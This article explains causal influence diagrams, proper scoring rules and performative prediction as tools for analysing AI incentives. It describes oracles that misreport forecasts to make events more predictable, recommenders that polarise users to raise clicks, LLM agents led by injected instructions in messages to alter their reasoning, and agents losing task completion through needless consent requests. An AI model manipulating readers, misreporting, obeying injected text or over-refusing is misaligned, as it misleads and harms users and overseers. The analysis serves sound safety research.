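# Causal influence diagrams and decision theory for oracles, predictors and the agents they predict

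## Causal diagrams, oracles and predictors

A causal influence diagram is a graph of cause and effect in which some variables are an agent's decisions and others are the quantities the agent tries to maximise. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to work out what a system could gain by influencing the people and things around it. They are also useful in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, when somebody has predicted the agent's choice. Both uses depend on how a prediction relates to the thing predicted, and this relation can form a loop in two quite different ways.

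Suppose a respected forecasting system announces that a company will go bankrupt within a week. The announcement makes investors lose confidence and pull out, which causes the company to fail. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show how a system that only answers questions can still influence the world.

Now suppose that someone who knows you well has forecast which of two options you will take, and has already acted on the forecast, say by putting money in a box or leaving it empty. Newcomb's problem is the famous version. Nothing you do now can change the forecast, but it still tends to match your choice because your disposition, which the forecaster studied beforehand, causes both. Past forecasts and outcomes could be just as strongly correlated in either case, so you can't tell the two cases apart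 from the correlation alone.

The forecasting system in the bankruptcy story is an oracle, a system that only outputs answers to questions. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) describe oracle AI as a design proposed for safety, since an oracle makes forecasts without autonomously pursuing goals and could still be useful for many purposes. The forecaster who filled the box is a predictor, a person or system that forecasts an agent's decision. Some authors call an oracle a "Predictor", which can cause confusion because an oracle can be asked about anything, not just what one agent will do.

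### Seeing a warning and issuing one

This invented example has three binary variables. Z is the state of a company's finances, X is whether an oracle publishes a bankruptcy warning, and Y is whether the company goes bankrupt. Weak finances make both the warning and bankruptcy more likely, and the warning itself makes bankruptcy more likely by scaring off lenders. The arrows therefore run Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y.

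| Finances (Z) | Share of companies | Chance of a warning | Chance of bankruptcy after a warning | Chance of bankruptcy without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 80% | 90% | 50% |
| Sound | 80% | 20% | 30% | 10% |

Read as a Bayesian network, the graph is a compact way to write down a joint probability distribution. Each variable gets a table of probabilities given its parents, meaning the variables with arrows into it, and multiplying the tables gives the probability of any combination: P(Z) × P(X given Z) × P(Y given Z and X). That is enough for conditioning, which means updating beliefs on learning that a variable has a value. Of 100 companies, 20 are weak and 16 of those get a warning; 80 are sound and 16 of those get one too. So half of the companies with a warning are weak, and

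P(Y = bankrupt given X = warning) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60.

Suppose instead that a hacker publishes a fake warning about a company picked at random. This is an intervention, written do(X = warning): something outside the system sets the variable and so cuts the arrows into it. The fake warning carries no news about the finances, and the chance that they are weak stays at 20%:

P(Y = bankrupt given do(X = warning)) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42.

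The same two sums for "no warning" give about 0.12 for seeing and 0.18 for doing. Companies with a warning thus fail 48 percentage points more often than companies without one. Issuing a warning raises the risk by 24 points, and the other 24 points of the gap come from the companies' finances.

Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (a 1995 paper whose online copy has the later date), give a general method for finding the distribution after an intervention. They delete one factor from the product, here P(X given Z), and fix X at its new value in the other factors. In their example, someone who sees a garden sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably did not rain, but someone who has just switched it on can infer neither.

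A plain Bayesian network does not justify this deletion, because its arrows need not be causal. Reversing the arrow between Z and X and adjusting the tables would produce a network that fits every observation equally well. Intervening on X in that network would give the wrong answer, 0.60, because there would be no arrow into X to delete. A causal Bayesian network adds the claim that the arrows point from causes to effects. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) presents the models as levels of a hierarchy developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which each higher level allows more questions but requires stricter assumptions.

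At the top of that hierarchy stands the structural causal model, which handles counterfactuals. Say a company received a warning and failed. Would it have failed anyway? A structural causal model makes each variable a deterministic function of its parents and a private noise term, so that all the chance sits in the noise. Let the noise for Y be a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, with bankruptcy whenever it falls below the chance in the table. Then the calculation has three steps:

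1. Condition on what happened. Among companies with a warning that failed, 75% are weak. A weak one must have drawn a number below 0.9, a sound one a number below 0.3.
2. Set X to "no warning", which lowers the thresholds to 0.5 and 0.1.
3. Recompute. The answer is 0.75 × 5/9 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 0.5.

If each company instead drew two independent numbers, one for the case with a warning and one for the case without, every entry in the table would stay the same and the answer would be 0.4. The causal Bayesian network does not determine which answer is right. This matters for proposals that reward an oracle based on what would have happened if nobody had read its answer.

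### Which paths carry information

In a larger graph, a test called d-separation can often determine without arithmetic whether learning one variable's value could change beliefs about another. It checks each path between the two variables, whichever way the arrows point.

In a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C, information flows between A and C until somebody learns B, which blocks it. In a collider A → B ← C, information flows only after somebody learns B or something downstream of B. Pearl's burglar alarm, which Everitt and colleagues use to illustrate causal graphs, is an example of a collider. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off the alarm, which prompts a call from the security company. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, but after the call, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely.

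If the observed variables block every path between two variables, the two are independent given those observations, whatever the probabilities in the tables. An open path only guarantees that some choice of probabilities makes them dependent.

A direct arrow and a fork through the company's finances both connect the warning (X) to the bankruptcy. Knowing the finances closes the fork. Intervening on the warning also closes it, because the intervention cuts the fork's arrow into X.

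In the predictor story, only a fork remains, in which a common cause U affects both X and Y. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) works out the extreme case, where U equals 1 with probability p and both X and Y copy it. Then P(Y = 1 given X = 1) is 1, while P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) is p. Let U be your disposition, X your choice and Y the predictor's forecast. An onlooker who sees you choose option 1 can be certain that the predictor forecast it. If somebody forces you to choose option 1, the probability that the predictor forecast it is still p.

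*A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013; a 1994 conference paper that went online later) gives an older example with the same structure, in which a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. If smoking did no harm, smokers would still get more cancer, but taking up smoking would not raise anyone's risk. Almost everyone accepts this conclusion when the common cause is a gene. Rival decision theories differ on whether it carries over to a predictor, and so on which of the two probabilities an agent should use when weighing its own choice.

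### Decisions, utilities and the smallest oracle

A causal influence diagram adds agents to a causal graph by dividing its nodes into three types. An agent sets the decision nodes and tries to maximise the expected sum of the utility nodes. All other nodes are chance nodes. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, usually dotted, that shows what the agent knows when it decides.

Everitt and colleagues use the running example of a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve its user's fitness. The right intake depends on the user's physical activity, but the diagram has no information link from activity to the decision. The system has only a fitness tracker's step count, which is an effect of activity. The diagram therefore shows both the information available to the system and its objective.

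The diagram doesn't specify how the agent decides. Every chance and utility node has a probability table, but the decision node has none until the agent adopts a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) also leaves the decision rule unspecified in a structural causal model, where every node has a noise term and every node except the decision has a function. The decision's noise term lets the agent choose at random. Adding a policy supplies the missing function and produces an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions and counterfactuals have their usual definitions.

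The smallest diagram of an oracle has four nodes. The question is a chance node, with an information link to the answer, which is the decision node. The world state, such as next week's share price, is another chance node. The reward is the utility node, with arrows from the question, the answer and the world state, because whether an answer is correct depends on all three.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives two versions of the diagram, one with an arrow from the answer to the world state and one without. The version without the arrow describes ordinary supervised learning, where the correct labels don't depend on the system's output, so the system can earn reward only by matching them. With the arrow, the system can also earn reward by changing the world. For example, the oracle can predict that a share will be worthless,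 and if enough people trust the prediction, the company fails and the answer is scored as correct. Whether the arrow belongs in the diagram depends on who reads the answer and when somebody checks it, and inspecting the oracle's code would not reveal either.

A diagram can include a reward node even for a system that has finished training and no longer receives any reward. Everitt and colleagues call the utility "a kind of fiction" in such cases, but it still helps to predict what the system does, because the system goes on acting as if it were maximising its training reward. They concede that this way of modelling reveals little about failures caused by limited reasoning or adversarial inputs. The diagram shows what a competent optimiser would have reason to do, and how closely a given system resembles one is a separate empirical question.

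### Scoring a forecast

So far we have treated answers as either correct or incorrect, but many useful answers are probabilities, and a forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens. The usual way to grade such forecasts is with a proper scoring rule. Let S(p, q) be the score a forecaster expects when it reports p and believes q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) is at least as high as S(p, q) for every p, and strictly proper if reporting q is the only way to reach the maximum.

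The quadratic score is the easiest to check by hand. In its two-outcome form, the Brier score, a forecaster who reports p receives −(1 − p)² if the event happens and −p² if it does not. Its expected score is

−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

Only the first term on the right contains the report, and it reaches its maximum of zero when p = q. With a belief of 0.7, an honest report has an expected score of −0.21, a report of 0.9 has −0.25, and a report of 1 has −0.30. Oesterheld and colleagues give a version for any number of outcomes, which is twice the probability assigned to the outcome that happened minus the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities. With two outcomes, this equals twice the Brier score plus one, so the incentives are the same.

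Many scoring rules that look sensible are not strictly proper. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability it gave to whatever happened. If it believes an event has probability 0.7, reporting 0.7 scores 0.58 on average and reporting 1 scores 0.70, so the rule rewards exaggeration. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of that probability, is strictly proper. It is also the negative of the cross-entropy loss used to train large language models, so proper scoring is already widely used in machine learning.

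All of this assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. The assumption makes q(1 − q) in the formula above a constant that the forecaster can ignore. If announcing p shifts q, the forecaster has a reason to steer the event towards near-certainty, where that term approaches zero. Boeken and colleagues therefore treat a published forecast F as an intervention and compare it with the distribution of outcomes given do(F). In the oracle diagram, the absence of an arrow from answer to world state represents McCarthy's assumption.

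### From decision analysis to AI safety

Causal influence diagrams derive from influence diagrams and causal graphs. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention of influence diagrams to the mid-1970s, when decision analysts wanted something more manageable than decision trees. Those diagrams already had decisions, chance variables and information links, but their arrows stood for probabilistic dependence. The do-operator came from the work on causal graphs by Pearl and others.

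Heckerman and Shachter use a bet on a fair coin to show that an ordinary influence diagram can omit a causal effect. If the coin is not in the diagram, the chance of winning is one half whichever side you bet on, so the diagram needs no arrow from the bet to the win. But on any particular toss, changing the bet changes whether you win. They defined "causal influence diagrams" to fix this, a quarter of a century before the papers that brought the term into AI safety.

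From 2019 on, Everitt and his co-authors required arrows to be causal throughout the diagram, whereas earlier writers had often required this only downstream of the decisions. The larger change was in the diagrams' purpose. Decision analysts drew them to help a person choose well. In the AI safety papers, the decision-maker is a machine learning system, and the person drawing the diagram wants to know what that system will try to do. The approach is still in use, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states its central problem in terms of these diagrams.

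## How incentives are read from a causal influence diagram

An analyst can read a system's incentives from the arrows of a causal influence diagram without knowing the probabilities behind them. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, add that someone who knows these incentives can predict a capable agent's behaviour, though imperfectly, even without knowing how the agent works inside.

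*Agent Incentives*, the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues, defines four concepts: value of information, response incentive, value of control and instrumental control incentive. The definitions use the structural version of the diagram described earlier, which the paper calls a structural causal influence model. The model ⟨G, E, F, P⟩ consists of the diagram G, the noise variables E, the functions F for every node except the decision, and a probability distribution P over the noise. Each variable takes finitely many values, and the noise variables are independent. D denotes the decision, and U denotes the sum of the utility nodes. A policy π is optimal if it maximises expected U.

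Many models fit the same diagram. Whether a variable X is worth knowing is a property of a model, because it depends on the model's functions and probabilities. The diagram alone shows only whether at least one model that fits it has this property. If one does, the diagram "admits" the property.

### What a diagram can prove

A graphical criterion is a rule for deciding from the arrows alone whether a diagram rules out an incentive. In the doctoral thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) explains the two standards for judging a criterion. A criterion is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive, the incentive is absent from every model that fits the diagram. It is complete if it rules out every incentive that is absent from all those models. Proving completeness requires showing that, whenever the criterion does not rule out an incentive, the incentive is present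 in at least one model that fits the diagram.

In the diagram O → D → U, the agent observes O and then makes a decision D, which affects its utility U. Once D is fixed, O gives no further information about U, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring O, whatever the three variables represent.

All four criteria below are sound and complete for diagrams with one decision. When a criterion rules out an incentive, no model with that diagram has it, but when a criterion allows an incentive, a particular system may still lack it.

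### What the agent could use

Value of information is the amount by which an agent could do better if it saw X before deciding:

(highest expected U with the link X → D) − (highest expected U without it).

Carey illustrates this with a player who earns 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed and 0 for a wrong guess. Seeing the coin first raises the player's expected reward from 0.5 to 1, so the value of information is 0.5. The definition applies only when X is not downstream of the decision, because otherwise adding a link from X to the decision would create a cycle.

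The criterion uses d-separation. After adding the link X → D if it is missing, one checks whether X is d-connected to any utility node downstream of D, given D and everything else the agent observes. If it isn't, X has no value of information in any model.

The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues applies this test to its calorie-recommending system. Suppose the system also receives an estimate of walking distance, computed from the step count alone. The step count blocks every path from the estimate to the user's fitness, so the estimate is useless. Physical activity passes the test even though the system cannot observe it, which is a reason to expect the system to infer activity from the step count.

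Soundness follows directly from d-separation, but completeness was harder to prove, because utility can depend on X without X affecting the best decision. According to Everitt and colleagues, an attempted proof from 1999 did not account for this. They complete the proof by constructing, for every diagram that passes the test, a model in which knowing X increases the expected utility the agent can achieve.

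There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X. A policy responds to X if, for some value x and some setting of the noise, D(x) differs from D. Here D is the decision the policy produces, and D(x) is the decision it would produce if X were set to x while all the noise stayed the same.

A diagram admits a response incentive on X exactly when its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to D. The minimal reduction is the diagram with the information links removed from all observations that failed the value-of-information test.

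One of the two concepts can apply to a variable when the other does not. In the paper's example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. By assumption, race affects which high school students attend, which affects their education and, in turn, their grade. Gender has no effect on the grade, so the link from gender to the prediction is removed. The link from high school stays, which leaves the path race → high school → predicted grade.

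The diagram therefore admits a response incentive on race, although the predictor never sees an applicant's race. Race has no value of information, because it adds nothing once the predictor knows the school. If the university withholds the school from the predictor, the predictor can no longer respond to race, but race would then have value of information.

Here a response incentive on race is a fairness problem, because it exists exactly when all optimal predictors are "counterfactually unfair", meaning that changing an applicant's race would change the prediction. In other cases designers want a response incentive. For example, an AI system should respond to its shutdown button.

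### What the agent could gain by influencing

Value of control has the same form as value of information, except that the agent gets to choose how X behaves. X has positive value of control if

highest expected U over π and g > highest expected U over π,

where g is a replacement for X's function that uses only X's own parents and noise. In the coin game, a player who could fix the coin to land heads would always win, so control of the coin is also worth 0.5.

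The criterion for value of control is a directed path from X to a utility node in the minimal reduction. The path may pass through the decision. For example, better firmware in the fitness tracker has value of control because it makes the step count more informative.

Value of control does not take into account what the agent can influence. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it has no way to bring that about. Everitt's 2019 paper called value of control an "intervention incentive", and Carey and colleagues argue that this overstated the incentives that shape a policy.

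An instrumental control incentive counts only the influence that runs through the agent's own decision. Let X(d) be the value X would take if the agent chose d. Let U(X(d)) be the total utility if X took that value while the agent's actual decision stayed the same and affected everything else as before. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, there are observations and an alternative decision d for which

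E[U(X(d)) given the observations] ≠ E[U given the observations].

In other words, if the agent could choose its effect on X separately from its other effects, the choice would matter. This is a nested counterfactual because X is forced to take the value that would result from a hypothetical decision.

The criterion is the simplest of the four. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. The proof of soundness takes two steps:

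1. If no path leads from D to X, then X(d) equals X for every d, and forcing X to take that value changes nothing.
2. If no path leads from X to a utility node, then forcing any value on X leaves the utility as it was.

To prove completeness, Carey takes a diagram with a path from D through X to utility and builds a model in which D is 0 or 1, each later node on the path copies the node before it, and all other nodes are 0. Utility then equals D, so the agent chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had with D = 0, the nodes after X copy that 0 and utility falls to 0.

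In Carey and colleagues' running example, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online and cares about students' test results. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so there is an instrumental control incentive on attendance. Illness also affects attendance, and the lecturer would eliminate it if they could, so illness has value of control. But no path leads from the decision to illness, so there is no instrumental control incentive on it.

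### A recommender that shifts opinions

The best-known application in Everitt and colleagues' paper is a system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. Its diagram has five nodes. The user's original opinions affect a model of those opinions, which the system observes when it chooses the posts. The posts and the original opinions together determine the user's influenced opinions. Clicks are the utility node and depend on the posts and the influenced opinions.

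The path posts → influenced opinions → clicks meets the criterion, so the system may have an incentive to shift what the user thinks. For example, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, in which case the system could get more clicks by stirring up emotions.

To illustrate the definition, suppose all users start out moderate. A political feed polarises half of them and an apolitical feed polarises none.

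| | Click rate on political posts | Click rate on apolitical posts |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate users | 30% | 40% |
| Polarised users | 60% | 20% |

The political feed has an average click rate of 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45%, against 40% for the apolitical feed, so the optimal policy is to show political posts. If users saw the political feed but had the opinions that they would have had after the apolitical one, the click rate would fall to 30%. Because this differs from 45%, there is an instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions. It is also below 40%, so the political feed is optimal only because of its effect on opinions.

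If users had been polarised from the start, the political feed would have reached 60%. Their original opinions therefore have a value of control of 15 percentage points. But there is no instrumental control incentive on those opinions, because the posts cannot change what users thought before seeing them.

The proposed redesign changes the system's reward but not its abilities. A separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts how many clicks each post would get, and the system is rewarded for those predicted clicks. This removes the arrow from influenced opinions to utility. With the numbers above, the political feed now earns 30% and the apolitical feed 40%, so the system switches to apolitical posts. It still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, so it still looks for posts the user would like.

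All this holds only if the prediction is about the original user. A model trained on data from people who have already scrolled through a polarising feed would reintroduce the polarisation. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw that post on its own.

In Carey's version, the reward is the number of clicks the user would have given after seeing posts that change nobody's opinions. No experiment can measure this number directly, because the user has seen the real posts. Carey points to work from 2022 that, under certain assumptions, infers users' hidden opinions from gradual shifts in their behaviour. Both versions are path-specific objectives, which exclude from the reward any effect that travels along a chosen path.

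Opinions can still change after the incentive is removed. If moderate users in the invented example clicked on 45% of political posts, the redesigned system would show them political posts and half would still become polarised, as a side effect. Carey defines an impact incentive to cover such effects. It is present when every optimal policy moves X some distance from where a baseline policy would leave it. Its criterion is weaker, since it requires only that X and a utility node both be downstream of the decision.

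One remedy is to penalise the system for any change in users' opinions. This restores the arrow from influenced opinions to utility and creates an instrumental control incentive again, but the incentive is now to keep opinions as they are. Carey thinks this may be appropriate when designers want a recommender to counteract extremist content that other people post. It would be less desirable if users were discovering new interests.

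### An oracle in two diagrams

The two versions of the oracle diagram differ only in whether there is an arrow from the answer to the world state. The four criteria give the following results for the world state.

| Concept, applied to the world state | No arrow from answer to world state | Arrow from answer to world state |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Possible | Not defined |
| Response incentive | Ruled out | Ruled out |
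| Value of control | Possible | Possible |
| Instrumental control incentive | Ruled out | Possible |

Without the arrow, no path leads from the answer to the world state, so the oracle cannot increase its reward by influencing the world. The grade predictor's diagram has this structure, but it omits an effect of the predictions. The university uses them to decide whom to admit, so a student with a low prediction may never receive a university grade.

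With the arrow, the path answer → world state → reward meets the criterion. In the earlier invented example, a company with weak finances has a 90% chance of going bankrupt after a published warning and a 50% chance without one. Suppose the oracle knows the finances and scores 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one. Forecasting bankruptcy then scores 0.9 on average. If the forecast stayed the same but the company fared as it would have without the warning, the average would be 0.5, so the other 0.4 comes from the oracle's influence on the company.

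Value of control does not distinguish the two diagrams, because even an oracle whose answers nobody reads would score better in a more predictable world. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues used value of control to analyse question-answering systems, so it had to treat incentive and ability separately. According to the paper, a counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only for answers nobody reads, still has an incentive to influence the world in the rewarded cases but is unable to do so. An instrumental control incentive requires both incentive and ability, so the oracle has none in those cases.

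The table has a "not defined" entry because, when the answer helps to determine the outcome, the oracle cannot look up the outcome first and then report it. At best, it can work out how the outcome would depend on its answer, which is the relationship a reaction function describes.

### Where the models fail

The criteria don't measure how strong an incentive is. An oracle that one hobbyist consults about exchange rates has the same diagram as one whose forecasts a central bank publishes. It is also unknown how often an incentive is present when the diagram admits one. Carey suggests it might be possible to prove that the incentive is nearly always present, as mathematicians have proved that d-connected variables are nearly always dependent, but nobody has done so yet.

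The arrows also have to be right, and data on how the system behaves may not reveal a mistake. In an example in the thesis's appendix, a variable W copies the decision D, and utility is W + D. The true diagram has the path D → W → U and hence an instrumental control incentive on W. A second diagram omits the arrow from W to U and sets utility to 2 × D. Both produce the same distribution under every policy, yet the second shows no incentive on W. Exposing the error would require intervening on W.

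Everitt and colleagues reply that designers often know the arrows because they chose the system's objective and inputs themselves. That is fair for the arrows into the reward and the decision, but the most important arrow for an oracle runs from its answer to the world, and that arrow depends on what readers do. They also concede that causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in causal diagrams. An oracle's influence could well grow as its reputation does.

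A harder problem is that the incentives read from a diagram can depend on which part of a system counts as the agent. Carey, who credits the example to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, considers a Q-learner. This is a reinforcement learning system that estimates the reward to expect from each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest estimate. If the whole system is the agent and the actual reward is its utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on the next state, because the action affects the next state and the next state affects the reward.

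If only the part that picks the highest estimate counts as the agent, its utility is the estimate, which depends only on the current state and the action. The next state is then a side effect and the incentive disappears, even though the program and its behavior are unchanged. The program's influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to the reward as before.

A modeller could make any oracle look harmless in the same way, by defining its utility as its own estimate of its score, so that no path runs through the world state. A finding that an oracle is harmless is therefore only as reliable as the choice of agent and utility. Carey discusses more principled ways to identify decisions, using the mechanisms behind the variables, but finds that these also depend on what the modeller counts as a mechanism.

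Calculating the strength of an instrumental control incentive requires knowing what would happen if the agent's decision took one value for some purposes and another value for the rest. Experiments cannot show this without further assumptions. A person also needs enough causal knowledge to draw the diagram, but one with abundant experimental data may be able to test for the unwanted behaviour directly, without the diagram. Carey writes that only a handful of later works have tried to use incentive concepts in practical experiments.

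### Several decisions

Most agents make more than one decision, and an incentive at one decision can depend on what the agent does at the others. Carey gives the example of a lock that opens on the combination 9, 9. If the agent has set the first dial to 9, it has an instrumental control incentive on the second dial at its second decision. It has no such incentive after setting the first dial to 8, because nothing it does next will open the lock.

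When a diagram has several decisions, one can ask whether an incentive arises under every optimal policy, at least one optimal policy, every policy whether optimal or not, or at least one policy whether optimal or not. The last condition is the easiest to meet. Carey shows that if the single-decision criterion rules out an incentive after all the other decisions are replaced with chance nodes, the incentive is absent in all four senses.

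Completeness is harder to prove. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proves it for value of information in "soluble" diagrams, where the agent can make each decision optimally without knowing which rules it followed for earlier ones. An agent that remembers all its past observations and decisions always satisfies this condition, and so do some agents that forget. The criterion deletes information links that fail the d-separation test, one at a time, until no remaining link fails. An observation of a chance node can be valuable exactly when its link remains.

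The single-decision proof makes X a coin flip and rewards the agent for matching it. This fails here because an agent that can also observe X at a later decision can match it then, so it doesn't need to observe X at the earlier one. Van Merwijk and colleagues repair the proof with a puzzle involving two hidden random bits. The agent's earlier decision determines which bit it observes at the later decision, where it must name one of the bits and state its value. It earns one point for a correct value and another if the bit it names is the one X picks out. To be sure of both points, the agent must use the earlier decision to reveal the bit that X picks out, which requires observing X at that decision.

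No complete criterion is known for diagrams that are not soluble, such as one with two decisions that affect the same utility and cannot observe each other. Carey's thesis proves part of what such a criterion would need. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) defines versions of the models that repeat over time and that modellers can assemble from smaller parts, so far only for a single agent.

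### Asking language models to draw the diagram

In all the work above, a human analyst draws the diagram, but in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a language-model agent draws a diagram of its own task. The agent calls functions to add nodes and arrows, and another function checks the diagram for cycles and disconnected parts. The agent then receives the diagram as text in its prompt, with an instruction to reason about consequences before acting. It can revise the diagram after each step.

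The researchers tested this on three sets of tasks with models from 2024. With GPT-4o, the agent refused 80% of the risky tasks on an emulated phone, 54 percentage points more than with an existing safety prompt. It refused 47% of the harmful code tasks, compared with 31% with a safety prompt and 18% with a basic one. The gain on openly harmful requests was smaller, at 13 percentage points, partly because the agent already refused many of them with the existing prompt.

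Revising the diagram mattered most on phone tasks, where dangers often appeared only partway through. Without revision, the refusal rate on those tasks was 37%. The method roughly tripled the cost of each action, but using a smaller model to draw the diagrams halved the cost on the code tests with almost no change in safety.

The paper's introduction reports no noticeable side effects on harmless phone tasks, but its results section reports losses of up to 14% in completed tasks for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mainly because the agents asked for consent before reading text messages.

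The agents never applied the graphical criteria, so these results are evidence about a prompting method, not about the criteria. The diagrams also contained nodes explicitly labelled as safety outcomes. Because the main comparisons are between whole prompting methods, they do not show how much of the benefit came from drawing causal arrows and how much from listing what could go wrong.

An attacker can also corrupt a diagram that an agent revises as it works. In ten phone tasks with malicious instructions hidden in messages or posts, Hahm and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes added incorrect nodes to their diagrams in response to the instructions. GPT-4o resisted the instructions in seven tasks with the diagram and in one with the existing safety prompt, but Qwen2.5-72B resisted them in three tasks with either method.

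## Answers that change the event they predict

A reaction function f describes how a published forecast changes the probability of the event it predicts. If an oracle announces the probability p, the event then has probability f(p). In the notation for interventions, f(p) = P(event | do(answer = p)). An answer is self-consistent if it is still correct after the announcement, that is, if p = f(p).

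Consider an invented firm that has a 10% chance of failing this year if nobody publishes a forecast. If an oracle publishes a probability p of failure, the chance becomes

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p.

If the oracle publishes nothing, the risk is 10%. Even a forecast of zero raises it to 20%, perhaps because lenders wonder why anyone was looking into the firm. Each additional 10 percentage points in the forecast add 4 points to the risk, so a forecast of 10% makes the risk 24%. The only accurate forecast is 1/3, the solution of p = 0.2 + 0.4p.

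### Whether a self-consistent answer exists

Social scientists argued about predictions that change the event they predict long before anyone proposed oracle AI. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can defeat itself, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. Grunberg and Modigliani replied with a theorem in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did Herbert Simon in a separate paper that year about election polls that sway voters.

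For a single probability, the proof is short. Since f(p) is itself a probability, f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. If f is continuous, the difference must equal 0 for some p, and that forecast is accurate. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both 1954 papers used, extends the argument to more than two outcomes.

The argument can fail if f is not continuous. Suppose the government rescues the firm whenever the published risk reaches 50%, so the firm has a 90% chance of failing after any lower forecast and a 10% chance otherwise. Then no forecast matches the risk that results from publishing it. Whether f jumps like this depends on who reads the forecast. A thousand lenders with different thresholds will produce something close to a smooth curve, but one government with a fixed rule will not.

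Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster in the 1954 model may never discover the correct answer, even when one exists, because doing so requires knowing the whole reaction function, including how far people believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

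Perdomo's own result requires neither continuity nor advance knowledge of f, but it lets the forecaster randomise. An algorithm can publish forecasts, observe the outcomes, and use them to construct a forecasting rule whose errors nearly cancel out on every test in a list fixed beforehand. In many cases this takes about as much data and computation as ordinary supervised learning.

In the rescue example, the rule could announce 49% half the time and 50% the other half. The firm would then fail in half of all cases, very close to the average forecast of 49.5%. But it would fail 90% of the time after a forecast of 49% and 10% of the time after a forecast of 50%. A test that compares only the averages would miss this, so the guarantee covers only the errors that the listed tests can detect.

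### Why the best-scoring answer can be wrong

An oracle that maximises its expected score will not necessarily give the self-consistent answer. With the quadratic score, the expected loss from publishing p about the firm is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.2 + 0.2p².

| Published forecast | Actual chance of failure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
| 10% | 24% | 0.202 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.222 |
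| 50% | 40% | 0.250 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.400 |

The oracle gets the most reward by reporting 0, even though the firm then fails one time in five. A reward-maximising oracle that understands how its readers will respond will therefore misreport.

The loss formula from the earlier discussion of scoring shows why. If the oracle reports p and the actual chance of failure is q, the expected loss is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Reporting 0 adds 0.04 to the loss through inaccuracy, but it also lowers q from 1/3 to 0.2, which reduces the second term from 0.222 to 0.16. The oracle therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the firm's fate, because making that fate more predictable reduces the loss by more than the inaccuracy adds.

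Here the false forecast happens to help the firm. A weaker firm with f(p) = 0.4 + 0.4p has a self-consistent answer of 2/3, but the best-scoring report is 1, which raises its risk of failure to 80%. The score is the same whether the more certain outcome is survival or failure.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this problem into machine learning and named the two kinds of solution. Their example is a bank whose model judges an applicant risky. The bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In general, deploying a model with parameters θ produces a distribution of data, D(θ). Two definitions follow:

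- A model is performatively optimal if it minimises its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces. Comparing two models therefore means comparing two worlds.
- A model is performatively stable if, on the data its deployment has produced, no other model would have a lower loss. Here the comparison holds the world fixed.

For the firm, a forecast of 0 is optimal and a forecast of 1/3 is stable. Oesterheld and colleagues note that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is stable exactly when it is self-consistent.

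Repeated retraining tends to make the forecast stable. Suppose the firm's forecaster publishes 10%, observes that such firms fail 24% of the time, and publishes 24% next. The failure rate then moves to 29.6%, then 31.8%, and each round removes 60% of the remaining distance to 1/3. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upwards at or above some minimum rate) and if small changes to the model have sufficiently small effects on the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

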